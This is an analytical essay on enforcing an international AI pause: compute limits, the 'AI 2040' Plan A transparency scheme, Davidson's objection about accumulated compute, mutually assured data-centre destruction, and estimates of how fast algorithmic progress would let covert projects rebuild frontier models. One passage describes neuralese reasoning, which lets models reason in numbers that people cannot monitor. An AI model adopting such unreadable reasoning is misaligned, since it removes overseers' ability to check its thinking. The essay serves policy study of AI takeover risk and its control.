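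The level at which an agreement freezes AI also matters. *AI breakout time a mechanism for an enforceable AI pause* argues that each new model helps developers build its successor, so a violator who starts closer to dangerous capabilities would reach them sooner. The hardwired pause would keep the best approved models in wide use. Inference-only chips could not train a successor, but the approved models could still help someone with hidden training chips write code and devise better methods.

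Mint's article suggests one exception to the chip limits. Researchers could use training-capable chips in internationally governed "scientific preserves" for work they declared openly. Some of that work could make training more efficient, so whoever ran the preserves would have to decide which projects to allow. They would face much the same problem of definition as Scher and colleagues' technical body.

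### Restricting the supply of compute and letting research continue

One participant in the online debate about AI 2040, a scenario in which the United States and China slow AI development by treaty, proposed a simpler approach. Governments would heavily restrict the supply of compute and not try to stop algorithmic progress. Research would continue, but much more slowly for lack of chips. The participant thought this alone would gain 15 to 30 years in many possible futures.

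Under the table's assumptions, that would require the compute needed to fall by a factor of only 1.26 to 1.6 each year, instead of 3. The participant gave no calculation, and a different starting point or better inspection would change these figures. Still, the estimate seems to depend on scarce compute alone slowing research by a very large amount.

Another participant wanted to go further and destroy many of the existing chips, the factories and the most advanced lithography machines. Governments would also break up the teams that knew how to build them. A respondent, apparently one of the scenario's authors, called the idea plausible but raised a problem with hidden chips. A covert project with 100,000 chips would gain little in a world full of data centres, but it might be the only one able to train a frontier model if the world had dismantled its chip industry. After ten years it might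 have made its methods ten or a hundred times more efficient, and be a few years from automating AI research. The respondent did not claim to know which danger was greater.

If research stayed public, the hidden project could also use everyone else's discoveries. Once published methods had cut the required compute tenfold, its 100,000 chips could do what would have taken a million when the factories closed. A government that had complied with the agreement would know the same methods but have no chips to run them on.

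## The view that research should stay public while its pace is held down

In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo and five co-authors recommend publishing nearly all research, though they accept that hidden projects would learn from it. The group is best known for its earlier scenario AI 2027, which predicted the rise of coding agents in early 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The new scenario's main branch, Plan A, is a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, the United States and China agree to prevent AI systems from rapidly automating AI research, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

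Algorithms are hard to keep secret because a researcher can remember a good idea and take it elsewhere. Under the plan, the member countries, called the Consortium, would therefore not try to stop ideas from spreading. If companies must publish every discovery at once, they gain little by making it first and should spend less on looking for new ones. AI would then improve mainly because permitted training runs got larger. A covert project could copy the published methods but would still need its own data centres.

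Plan A therefore holds back software much more than hardware, which is the reverse of Fithian's hardwired pause.

### What would be public

*AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement to the scenario, divides data centres into research centres, which train models and run experiments, and inference centres, which only run approved models. Anyone could read the research centres' code and experiment records and rent computing time there, with the same access as a company's own researchers. Weights, some of the training data and a few other sensitive details would stay in a database that nobody could view directly.

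To protect the weights, the research centres would send out only about one megabyte of information a second, and a copy of everything they sent would go into a public database. At that speed, sending out a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, would take 23 days even if nothing else used the channel. Sending the code for a new training method might take a few seconds. The limit doesn't cover every route, because the weights of approved models must also travel to the inference centres over a fast link.

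The scenario also separates methods that spread easily from methods that don't. New architectures (the basic designs of models) and better optimizers (the procedures that adjust the weights during training) spread easily, since a few pages can describe them. Three other kinds of progress are harder to copy:

- large libraries of training environments, which are practice tasks with graders for reinforcement learning
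- software engineered for particular hardware
- methods that work only with very large amounts of compute

Regulators would steer companies towards these kinds of progress. The third kind may protect less than it seems to, because a covert project could be large.

### Oversight as the main reason to publish

The supplement treats leaks to covert projects as a drawback of publishing. It favours openness mainly because governments and companies would make better decisions, and secondly because they would find it harder to abuse their power. Under Plan A, officials must decide which methods are too dangerous to use. Today the only experts with the latest information work for the companies those officials would regulate. If everything were public, academics and rival companies could check those experts' claims. Open records would also make cheating inside a declared data centre riskier, because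 a cheat could not predict what analyses outsiders would run.

In the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, a writer at METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, argues that full transparency would let outsiders check whether a company was following a rule just by looking, and that the rule would not have to anticipate every edge case. The writer had just helped to produce a report on the risk of AI companies losing control of their systems. METR had to justify each question to the companies by its connection to that risk, so it could not simply ask them to describe their training process. The companies could also redact their answers, and for months only a few people at METR could see and discuss all the material.

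The writer nevertheless expects a more limited arrangement built on third-party auditing. Full transparency would force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable intellectual property, and the United States would have to surrender much of its lead over China.

This is useful first-hand evidence that audits are a poor substitute for open records. It has little bearing on rebuilding, because the assessment doesn't discuss what a covert project would learn. An audit system also might not keep much secret. The supplement describes one option, filtered transparency, in which researchers and auditors work inside a security boundary and publish redacted reports. The researchers would still leave with what they know, and according to the supplement, they would probably be the main route by which algorithms leak.

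### Whether publication would slow research

The supplement uses "neuralese" to illustrate how publishing research affects incentives. Current models do much of their reasoning in written text that people can monitor, but a model could instead reason in neuralese, strings of numbers that people cannot read. Each company has a reason to investigate neuralese in case a rival does so first. If every rival could see and copy the results immediately, a company that adopted it would lose the ability to monitor its models and gain no lasting advantage.

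In the scenario's launch discussion, a reader objected that companies would either cut research sharply or switch to work useful only with their own data or hardware. AI Futures Project replied that discouraging algorithm research was "a feature, not a bug". Switching to such work would also help the plan by moving research towards methods that are hard to copy.

Other objections are harder to answer. One reader thought the plan neglected the advantage of moving first. If rivals need six months to start using a published method, its inventor still has a six-month lead. Another pointed out that researchers have published most of the important advances in AI freely, including Google's transformer. People who publish for recognition, or because they believe in open science, would lose nothing under Plan A.

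That second reader wanted penalties for sharing advanced methods. One of the scenario's authors replied that such restrictions would probably make it harder for the public to judge AI risks. The reader had also proposed that American and Chinese officials sit in each other's laboratories. Another participant noted that both governments would then learn of any very efficient method and could use it secretly. A publication ban would keep the method from everyone else, even though these two governments are the best able to cheat.

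Plan A uses incentives, but the Consortium could also ban particular methods. A participant in the AI Futures Project discussion described how such a ban might fail. In the participant's example, an Indian company publishes a vague paper about a training dataset that seems to make its model smarter. The American regulator, which has 200 staff, raises the matter with its Indian counterpart, but by then companies in Europe and America have probably copied the technique. The new models are only slightly better, and nobody wants a diplomatic fight over them. The participant doubted that this kind of regulation could slow progress by more than a factor of two.

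Even halving the pace of algorithmic progress would make a large difference over ten years. If the compute needed for a given capability normally falls threefold a year, it would fall about 59,000-fold in a decade. At half that pace, or threefold every two years, it would fall about 240-fold.

*AI 2040 transparency plan* gives rough guesses of how much progress would leak under three arrangements, and calls for security experts to improve on them. Under the strictest arrangement, researchers and auditors would live on site and send nothing out. The last column below applies the guesses to the 240-fold fall, assuming that a 50% leak would pass on half the improvement, measured on a logarithmic scale.

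| Arrangement | Share that leaks | Fall in compute needed by a covert project |
|---|---|---|
| Full research transparency | 67% | 40-fold |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 13-fold |
| Researchers confined to the site | 14% | 2-fold |

The table assumes that research moves equally fast in all three cases. If publication slowed research further, making the total fall about 46-fold instead of 240-fold, a covert project would gain no more than it would under filtered transparency at the original pace. Research would have to run about 30% slower than it would behind the security boundary. This seems possible, but neither the scenario nor the criticism of it shows that publication would slow research that much.

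### How long a covert project would need

The scenario includes an estimate, with 80% confidence, that a competent Chinese effort begun a year before the agreement could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median is about 1.5 million H100 equivalents, before allowing for the chance that inspectors find some of them. By comparison, Fithian estimated that training GPT-6 Astra took more than 100,000 chips, though those were probably faster than H100s. A method would be useless to such a project only if it needed far more compute than companies use today.

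One reader understood superintelligence to arrive in about 2044 in the branch that follows a Chinese covert project, and found this hard to believe. The pause takes full effect in early 2030, and in the branch where countries race instead, superintelligence arrives in 2031. The reader asked why a covert project would need more than ten years to do one year's work, especially with nearly all research public.

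The shortage of compute probably explains much of the gap. An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI systems do AI research to build better AI researchers. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, by Tom Davidson, cites an AI Futures Project estimate that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. Suppose the leading company in a race would have had a quarter of the world's compute, and the covert project has 0.5%. The project then has 50 times less compute, which by the same estimate makes it about 15 times slower, so it would need about 15 years to make the progress the company would have made in one.

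But this calculation leaves out the published research. If leaked methods had cut the covert project's compute needs 40-fold after ten years, they would have offset most of its disadvantage. The reader was therefore right to question an arrival date in the 2040s, which is plausible only if the Consortium actually holds algorithmic progress down.

A second challenge, similar to Byrnes's argument, is that a covert project could run more than a million minds if somebody discovered an algorithm as efficient as the human brain's. One reader estimates that the brain performs about a petaFLOP (10¹⁵ operations) a second, roughly the peak speed of a single H100. A reply in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* is that sudden improvements which work with far less than frontier compute have been rare, and that Plan A gives no obvious reason to expect more of them. That is reasonable, but even a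 small yearly chance of such an improvement adds up over a decade, and nobody could withdraw the method once it was published.

The plan's other protection is that legal projects would keep growing. A covert project that started with 0.5% of the world's compute and added little would have a tiny share by 2040, so the legal projects should have much stronger AI for defence. Davidson objects to the data centres that would make this possible.

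### Davidson's dry tinder objection

Under Plan A, the agreement pauses software progress in about 2030, when AI is close to an intelligence explosion, but compute keeps growing. If the agreement fails, the explosion starts with all the compute added during the pause. Davidson compares this to a city that stops a fire at its gates and then builds large wooden structures to study it, so that if the fire gets in, it spreads much faster than it would have before.

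He takes his compute figures from one of the scenario's supplements, in which the world's stock of compute grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year from 2030 to 2033. That is 2.1 orders over three years, or slightly more than 100-fold. He then counts one more year at 0.7 and six years at 0.2, which adds 1.9 orders, or about another 100-fold, by 2040.

Each tenfold increase in compute makes the explosion about five times as fast, so a hundredfold increase makes it about 25 times as fast and a 10,000-fold increase about 625 times. Multiplying compute by C multiplies the speed by about C^0.7. The table applies this to an explosion that would have lasted a year in 2030.

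| Year the agreement fails | Compute relative to 2030 | Speed of the explosion | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 1 | 1 year |
| 2033 | 100 | 25 | 15 days |
| 2040 | 10,000 | 625 | 14 hours |

The last row is uncertain. The supplement gives a range of 0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude a year after 2034, which puts the length between 5 and 37 hours. The row also extrapolates a rule of thumb a long way. Some research steps have to happen in order, and more chips may not shorten them much. But the objection doesn't depend on the last row. Even two weeks is much less than Finke's four-month notice period, and probably less than governments would need to agree on a response.

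Unused software ideas would pile up as well. Companies would keep publishing new methods, and the Consortium would decide which were too dangerous to use. A state that broke the agreement could start using all the banned methods almost at once, because they would already be public. More companies and countries would also acquire enough compute and software to start an intelligence explosion during the 2030s, so more of them would have to keep the agreement.

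Under Plan A, a state that leaves has almost nothing to rebuild, because its data centres are already running and the methods are public. It mainly has to redirect both to forbidden work. This cuts reconstitution time from about a year to days or hours, which makes leaving first more tempting.

How much this matters depends partly on what would have happened without Plan A. Davidson says that if an intelligence explosion was already 99% likely to kill everyone, a faster one would hardly be worse. If the risk was 10%, and a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion, Plan A could create a new danger.

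### Destroying each other's data centres

Davidson had raised this problem when he commented on a draft of the scenario. The scenario's answer is called mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, where China could destroy them, and its chips would need regular encrypted messages from China to keep working. China would put its data centres in Canada on the same terms. According to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the threat covers compute built after the agreement begins, so carrying it out would undo the growth that makes Plan A dangerous.

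Davidson gives three reasons to doubt that this would work. First, if the explosion takes days, inspectors who need several days to confirm a violation may be too late. The violator could also copy its new weights and methods to another site before losing its data centres, and would then start the next race ahead.

The second problem is the attack itself, because a violator might disable the shutdown mechanism in advance or fly in troops to defend the sites. The arrangement also gets harder with three parties. If some European data centres were within reach of the United States and others within reach of China, the United States would have to trust China to destroy its share. China and Europe could also cheat together.

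Davidson worries most about whether a government would choose to attack the data centres of a country that broke the agreement. Nuclear deterrence works because fear of retaliation restrains each side, but here the same fear would discourage the other country from enforcing the agreement. If the United States cheated and China destroyed the American data centres, China would expect to lose its own.

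The exchange would also leave China weaker relative to the United States. In the scenario, China has 20% of the world's compute in 2040 and the United States has 35%. Each country also keeps some compute in storage that the other cannot destroy, in proportion to what it had before the agreement. The United States has 80% of the stored total and China has 8%. After mutual destruction, China would have a tenth of America's compute instead of more than half.

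This may understate China's reasons to attack. By the rule behind Davidson's arithmetic, cutting the world back to roughly its 2030 compute would make an explosion that would have taken hours take about a year, apart from whatever the violator had already gained. China would still be behind, but it would have time to negotiate or threaten. However, it would have to strike within hours, and the damage would be enormous. Davidson argues that the attacks would have to include chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy, because otherwise the violator would quickly rebuild.

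He suggests that governments could let highly reliable AI systems bomb data centres without human approval when they detect a violation. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could then destroy most of two economies.

Davidson also worries that if the agreement failed, China would be in a much stronger position in any race that followed, because public algorithms and a more even division of compute would have brought it close to the United States in AI capability. He still thinks Plan A reduces the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it raises the chance of Chinese dominance.

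He leans towards limiting compute first and letting software improve slowly, although he is unsure which approach is safer. Improving AI through software probably makes it harder to monitor, and the methods could leak to covert projects. But governments that began this way could change course by building more data centres, while those that began with Plan A would have to destroy valuable ones.

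## How fast the compute needed for a fixed capability falls

Many of the calculations so far have assumed that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. Published estimates of the yearly fall range from less than twofold to sixtyfold. If a capability takes C FLOP to train today and the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, it will take C/gᵗ after t years. With g = 60, a training run that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would need about 10¹⁷ in five years, which one chip of the kind in the earlier examples could finish in under six minutes.

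That figure is unrealistically low. It is less than a hundred-thousandth of what Byrnes guesses a brain-like learning algorithm would need. A rate of sixtyfold might hold for a year or two, but g almost certainly gets smaller over a longer period.

### Catch-up progress and frontier progress

People use "algorithmic progress" for two quantities. Catch-up progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to match a capability that some model already has. Frontier progress is the rate at which better methods would improve the best models, given an assumption about compute growth. Scher (2025), who co-wrote the draft treaty that restricts research, separates the two in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*.

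Catch-up progress is the right measure for a state that wants to regain a capability it gave up. The state knows the capability is possible and roughly how to reach it, and it may be able to train on the outputs of older models. These advantages make it easier to match an existing model but help much less with building the first one. Catch-up progress is also easier to measure, because it requires only release dates, test scores and estimates of training compute. To measure frontier progress, researchers have to estimate how well old methods would have worked with far more compute than anyone used with them.

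A state that wants to go beyond the old frontier depends more on frontier progress. Training on a stronger model's outputs can greatly reduce the compute needed to copy that model, but Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that this doesn't let a developer with the same compute surpass the model.

### Estimates from threefold to sixtyfold

The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which covers hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023. It starts from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss (its average error in predicting the next token) from the number of weights N and the number of training tokens D:

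L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain however large the model and dataset became, and A, B, α and β are constants. The method treats later models as if they had more weights and more data than they did, and finds the yearly growth in these "effective" quantities that best fits the published results. On this estimate, the compute needed to reach a given loss halves about every eight months, a 22,000-fold fall over the period.

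Epoch AI has since recalculated the 95% interval with more data and puts it at 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year. The newsletter's author, who also worked on the 2024 paper, also points out that the formula assumes every developer had equally good methods at any given date, which is clearly false. Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting for this might reduce the growth rate by a factor of up to nine.

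Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used test scores instead of loss. Most AI tests become too easy within a year or two, so they combined 38 of them into a single capability scale covering 179 models. They then fitted a simple relationship:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the capability gained from more compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, since each generation used one training recipe. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

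The estimate of k comes from only 12 models. Using Llama 2 alone gives a fourfold yearly fall, and using Llama 3.1 alone gives a twentyfold fall. The full range is 1 to 50. When Ho and colleagues tracked the models with the best methods instead of the highest scores, the central estimate rose to ninefold. They left out models known to have learned from other models' outputs, so their estimate doesn't include the gains a rebuilding state could get from that method.

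Scher includes such models and uses a more direct method. For each of several scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten tests, he finds the models that reached that score with less training compute than any earlier model. He then fits a line through them to estimate how fast the compute needed fell between 2023 and 2025. The median fall across scores is sixteenfold a year. An average that gives more weight to the scores he considers more informative is 57-fold, which he rounds to 60. His best guess is twentyfold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

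The sixtyfold figure depends heavily on one score, 45 points, where the fitted line falls about 30,000-fold a year based on six models released within seven months. Without that score, the weighted average drops from 57-fold to about 25-fold. Only three scores have more than two years of data, and their falls are between 9-fold and 16-fold a year. These longer records are probably a better guide than the sixtyfold average for an agreement meant to last many years.

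A commenter on Scher's post suspected that two models trained with unusually large amounts of compute, Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3, had inflated the result. When Scher removed both, the median stayed at sixteenfold and the weighted average fell to 44-fold. The commenter withdrew the claim that these models drove the result but still thought the method overestimated progress. The commenter also agreed that threefold was too low for catch-up.

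Scher also compared two models from Alibaba's Qwen series. A smaller model released 7.5 months after Qwen2.5-72B outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute, which implies that the training compute needed for the same performance fell roughly fortyfold a year. But the smaller model writes much longer answers and costs more to run, which offsets some of the saving in training.

In December 2025, Scher predicted that by the end of September 2026 someone would match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, with about a twentieth of that compute. The commenter predicted about a thirteenth. The date has passed, so anyone with comparable scores and compute estimates can now check both predictions.

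### Why the estimates differ

The threefold estimate covers pretraining alone. Since 2023, developers have also improved models greatly through post-training, including reinforcement learning that teaches them to reason at length before answering. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that early reasoning models gained as much as they would have from ten times the pretraining compute. Scher's figures include these gains, but the compute he counts is almost all pretraining. He thinks post-training used less than a tenth as much compute in most of the models he studied.

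Loss and test scores also respond to different improvements. A developer that buys expert-written mathematics problems may greatly improve a model's mathematics score without much improving its predictions of ordinary text. Some of the gain in score is real progress and some is preparation for the test. Test questions may also leak into later training data, which would make newer models look more capable than they are.

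In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) argues that better data accounts for most of the measured gain, though he sees newer architectures, optimizers and reinforcement learning starting to contribute more. Training on another model's outputs can be especially effective. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early small model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. That 3% excludes the compute used to train the teacher, which a state would have to include if it had lost the teacher.

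The estimated rate also depends on how researchers select models. Scher's method looks for the model that reached each score with the least compute, so an underestimate of one model's compute can distort the result. Scher says a few such errors led an early version to estimate that the compute needed fell about 200-fold a year. Progress also looks faster when the first model to reach a score used far more compute than necessary. Grok 3 was the first model in the data to pass 45 points, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the same mark about a week later with an estimated tenth of the compute or less, although training did not become ten times more efficient in that week.

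The choice of target has a similar effect. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* discusses an older study of image recognition, in which the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 model, fell 44-fold in seven years. Early models can reach an easy target by using more compute, so better methods seem to matter less. If the target is hard, early models might need an almost unlimited amount of compute to reach it, so methods seem to explain nearly all the progress.

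After weighing these problems, Epoch AI guesses that the compute needed for a fixed capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of twofold to 50-fold. In its newsletter, Epoch AI calls the evidence "pretty shoddy".

### How much of the progress depends on scale

Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000-fold total by measuring individual improvements. They trained small transformers, put back older versions of components such as the optimizer one at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the newer components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The newer components and the move from LSTMs, the earlier design that transformers replaced, together reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate reductions would have given 21.7, so estimates that multiply individual improvements are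 likely to be too high.

They then added published estimates of the gains from better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the model for each token. The total was still only about 76-fold.

The researchers trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes to explain the gap. The transformer's advantage grew with compute, from 7.9-fold at an easy loss target to 29-fold at a harder one. Extrapolating the trend to about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the compute of notable models in 2023, gives an advantage of about 352-fold.

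A second change also mattered more at large scale. Until 2022, many developers followed a rule that favored larger models and relatively little data. DeepMind's Chinchilla study then found that weights and training data should grow in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the new rule cut the compute needed by another factor of 3.7 at 2023 scale. Smaller changes contribute a further factor of 2.6, which brings the total reduction to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, the two large changes account for 88% of the total. A transformer without its post-2017 improvements scaled almost exactly like a modern one, so those improvements don't seem to become more valuable with size.

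The compute needed to train a 2026 model already reflects both changes, so a state that rebuilds it can't gain again by switching from LSTMs to transformers. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate the problem with a series of mixture-of-experts models that grow each year but otherwise stay the same. Their efficiency seems to improve by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but it stays at twice that of ordinary transformers. A historical rate measured against an obsolete design may therefore be of little use in predicting how much the compute needed to match today's models will fall.

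C/gᵗ may also understate the compute that a small cluster would need. As the requirement falls, the state trains at a smaller scale, where some of the gains that lowered the requirement are weaker. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, methods improved about twentyfold in a decade, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law would give for hardware.

The largest experiments used about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and those with LSTMs used less than 10¹⁷, so the result for 2023 extrapolates the measured trend across about five orders of magnitude of compute. A small error in the slope would change that result a lot. The experiments also leave out post-training and don't directly test the effect of data. Epoch AI adds that capabilities have recently improved without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

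### Progress at the frontier and below it

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) uses the training compute of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. A regression then divides performance among compute, progress shared by all developers, each developer's own advantage, and a remainder specific to each model.

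Shared algorithmic progress cut the compute needed for a fixed capability by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, or a little over threefold a year. At the frontier, compute explains 80 to 90% of performance. The best model of the last period used nearly 5,000 times as much compute as the best model of the first.

The compute needed to reach a modest fixed score fell faster. Among major developers, the least compute used to reach 15% on the test, after correcting for lucky guesses, fell 50-fold. Mertens and colleagues say that the fall was close to 8,000-fold when they included small developers. A model first passed that mark in January 2023, 26 months before the end of the data. If the falls took that whole period, they amount to about 6-fold and 60-fold a year. The higher figure matches the upper end of Scher's range, but it is less reliable, because Mertens and colleagues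 mention it only as an unreported result and because, with so many small developers, at least one was likely to have a model that did unusually well on this test.

The efficiency of training methods also differs greatly between developers. By one estimate, Microsoft used compute about 61 times as efficiently as small developers, while DeepSeek used it only 2.3 times as efficiently. Much of Microsoft's advantage probably comes from its small Phi models, which were trained largely on synthetic data. Even after adjusting for developer and date, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th.

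A factor of 61 equals almost four years of progress at threefold a year. A state that knows only published methods could therefore need far more compute than one that has a leading company's data and engineers, even if both start on the same day. The recorded yearly fall in compute reflects both better methods across the field and the arrival of an unusually efficient developer, whose knowledge a rebuilding state may not have.

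### Byrnes's itemised account

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes lists what has changed since developers adopted the transformer. He credits improvements to the core algorithm with less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30% a year. Methods that let a model handle long documents probably matter a great deal, but he doesn't know how to quantify them. Engineering for particular chips might give a 20-fold saving over a careless first version, or a threefold saving over a more mature one. Better data clearly helps, but he doesn't estimate how much.

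He argues that the engineering gains are limited, since a chip can't be more than 100% busy. If such gains make up much of the measured progress, that progress can't continue at the same rate indefinitely.

Byrnes also questions Amodei's guess that methods improve about fourfold a year. Over seven years, that would make training about 16,000 times as efficient, which Byrnes finds implausible. He suspects double counting. For example, when a company buys more chips, the connections between them may become a bottleneck, reducing the share of their capacity in use from 60% to 40%. If engineers then restore it to 60%, the company may record a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, even though each chip does no more than before the purchase and the extra chips are already in the company's compute total.

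Byrnes says he has no experience of training language models, whereas Amodei has a great deal. Byrnes's account agrees fairly well with that of Gundlach and colleagues, but he relies heavily on their work, so the two shouldn't count as independent evidence. His account also concerns training from scratch. He thinks the price of running models is falling mostly because small models learn from ever-better large ones, and a rebuilding state might be able to train small models the same way.

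### What it costs to rebuild GPT-2

GPT-2 is a useful test because people have rebuilt it. OpenAI trained the model in 2019 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for 168 hours. At $8 per chip-hour, that cost about $43,000. In January 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy reported that a model trained with nanochat, his open-source project for training small language models, had beaten GPT-2's score on a set of 22 tests after 3.04 hours of training on eight H100s. The run cost about $73, a 600-fold fall in cost over seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year (Karpathy, quoted in Willison 2026).

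nanochat's *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100* credits better chips, software, algorithms and data, and suggests that 600-fold is an underestimate because further improvements are possible. In March the project's leaderboard showed a run of 2.02 hours after a change of dataset, down from 2.76 hours a month earlier.

Byrnes offers a rough split of the 600-fold fall:

| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
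| Cheaper computation | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Engineering for particular chips | 2.5 |
| Better data | 8 |

On this split, everything except hardware contributed a factor of 100, or about 1.9-fold a year. Byrnes offers these numbers to illustrate how his account could fit, not as measurements.

The reported costs allow a partial check of the sixfold figure for hardware. OpenAI used 5,376 chip-hours and nanochat used about 24, a 221-fold reduction, while the price of a chip-hour fell from $8 to about $3. If hardware contributed only sixfold in all, an H100 would do little more than twice as much work per hour as a TPU v3. That seems low, and Byrnes himself notes that newer chips suit transformers better than their price per operation suggests. If an H100 did eight times as much, hardware would account for about 21-fold of the fall in cost, and methods and data for about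 28-fold, or only about 1.6-fold a year.

Both figures are well below Scher's estimates for recent models. GPT-2 had no post-training to speed up, and people rebuild it at a small scale, where Gundlach and colleagues would expect slower progress. Averaging over seven years also smooths out any burst of progress soon after the model's release. GPT-2 is too weak for us to infer much from it about the compute needed to rebuild a 2026 model, but it provides rare evidence of how g changes over a period as long as a treaty might last.

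### Retraining with dated methods

Records of released models can't fully separate the effect of better methods from the effect of more compute, because methods improved as compute grew. Researchers could settle much of the question by training new models with the methods and data of past years, then measuring how much compute each combination needs to reach the same capability.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) measures the effects of newer data and newer model designs at small scale. Patel and Han chose a model recipe and a public text collection to represent each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained models on combinations of the two, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP each (about seven hours' work for one chip), and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. At the largest size, newer data reduced the compute needed for the same score by a factor of 12, and newer model designs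 reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Changing both reduced it 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, much less than the 44-fold that multiplying the two factors would suggest.

The table sets this result beside the other estimates. The yearly figures for Mertens and colleagues and for GPT-2 follow from the calculations above.

| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly factor | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
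| Patel and Han | Small models retrained with dated methods, 2019–2025 | 1.57 | 1.49–1.65 |
| GPT-2 rebuild | Methods and data only, 2019–2026 | 1.6–1.9 | None |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining at the scale of notable models, 2012–2023 | 2.1 | None |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining loss, 2012–2023 | 3 | 1.5–64 |
| Mertens and colleagues, shared progress | One test, 2022–2025 | 3.4 | None |
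| Mertens and colleagues, fixed score | Cheapest model from a major developer | 6 | About 60 with small developers |
| Ho and colleagues | Many tests, without distilled models | 6 | 1–50 |
| Scher | Cheapest model at each score, 2023–2025 | 16–60 | 2–200 around a best guess of 20 |

Patel and Han expect their method to miss some progress. Many improvements keep large training runs stable, which doesn't help a model small enough to train without trouble. They also left out synthetic data and post-training. But careful data selection may help small models more than large ones, so the 12-fold gain from data might shrink at frontier scale.

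A more decisive version would use about 10²² FLOP per run, a thousand times their maximum. At the chip speed assumed earlier and nanochat's price of $3 per chip-hour, each run would cost about $21,000, and all 49 combinations of their recipes and datasets would cost about $1 million. Tuning each old recipe properly would increase the total, possibly to several times that amount, but large AI companies could easily afford it.

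The experiment should also apply each year's post-training methods and use new tests that none of the training data could contain. Only half of the runs should be allowed to learn from a stronger model's outputs. If the two halves differed greatly, Scher's rates would apply mainly to states that still had a strong model to learn from. If the yearly gain rose steeply with compute even in the runs without those outputs, Patel and Han's 1.57-fold estimate would be too low for rebuilding frontier models.

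## Whether algorithmic research continues under limits

All estimates of algorithmic progress so far come from years when AI companies were growing very fast. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites growth of about 3.3-fold a year in the world's AI chips and two- to threefold a year in the staff of frontier companies. A halt would probably end growth on that scale. If algorithmic progress depends on that growth, required compute may not keep falling threefold a year throughout a ten-year agreement.

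### Progress when research stops growing

Economists often model research with a formula in which new ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, apply it to AI:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

When the compute that researchers use for experiments (E) grows at a steady rate, algorithmic efficiency (A) eventually grows at λ/β times that rate. A doubles when the compute needed for a capability halves, λ is how strongly more experiments speed up research, and β is how quickly ideas get harder to find. Halving the growth rate of experimental compute therefore eventually halves the rate of algorithmic progress. Adding human researchers to the formula gives much the same result, provided that growth in their number slows along with growth in compute.

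In this model, constant research effort still produces progress, but less each year. If efficiency was growing at rate g when the halt began, it rises by a factor of (1 + βgt)^(1/β) after t years. Cunningham and colleagues estimate λ/β at about 1, because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The table uses that value and a starting growth rate of threefold a year.

| Research effort during the halt | Fall in required compute over ten years, β = 1 | Same, β = 0.5 |
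|---|---|---|
| Keeps tripling every year | 59,000-fold | 59,000-fold |
| Doubles at once, then stays level | 23-fold | 77-fold |
| Stays level | 12-fold | 42-fold |
| Drops to a tenth, then stays level | 2-fold | 7-fold |

On these numbers, a halt that only stopped research from growing would slow progress by far more than the factor of two that seemed optimistic for Plan A's regulators. The compute needed for a frontier training run would take over 50 years, instead of about six, to fall a thousandfold, which is enough to let the run be hidden on 100 chips.

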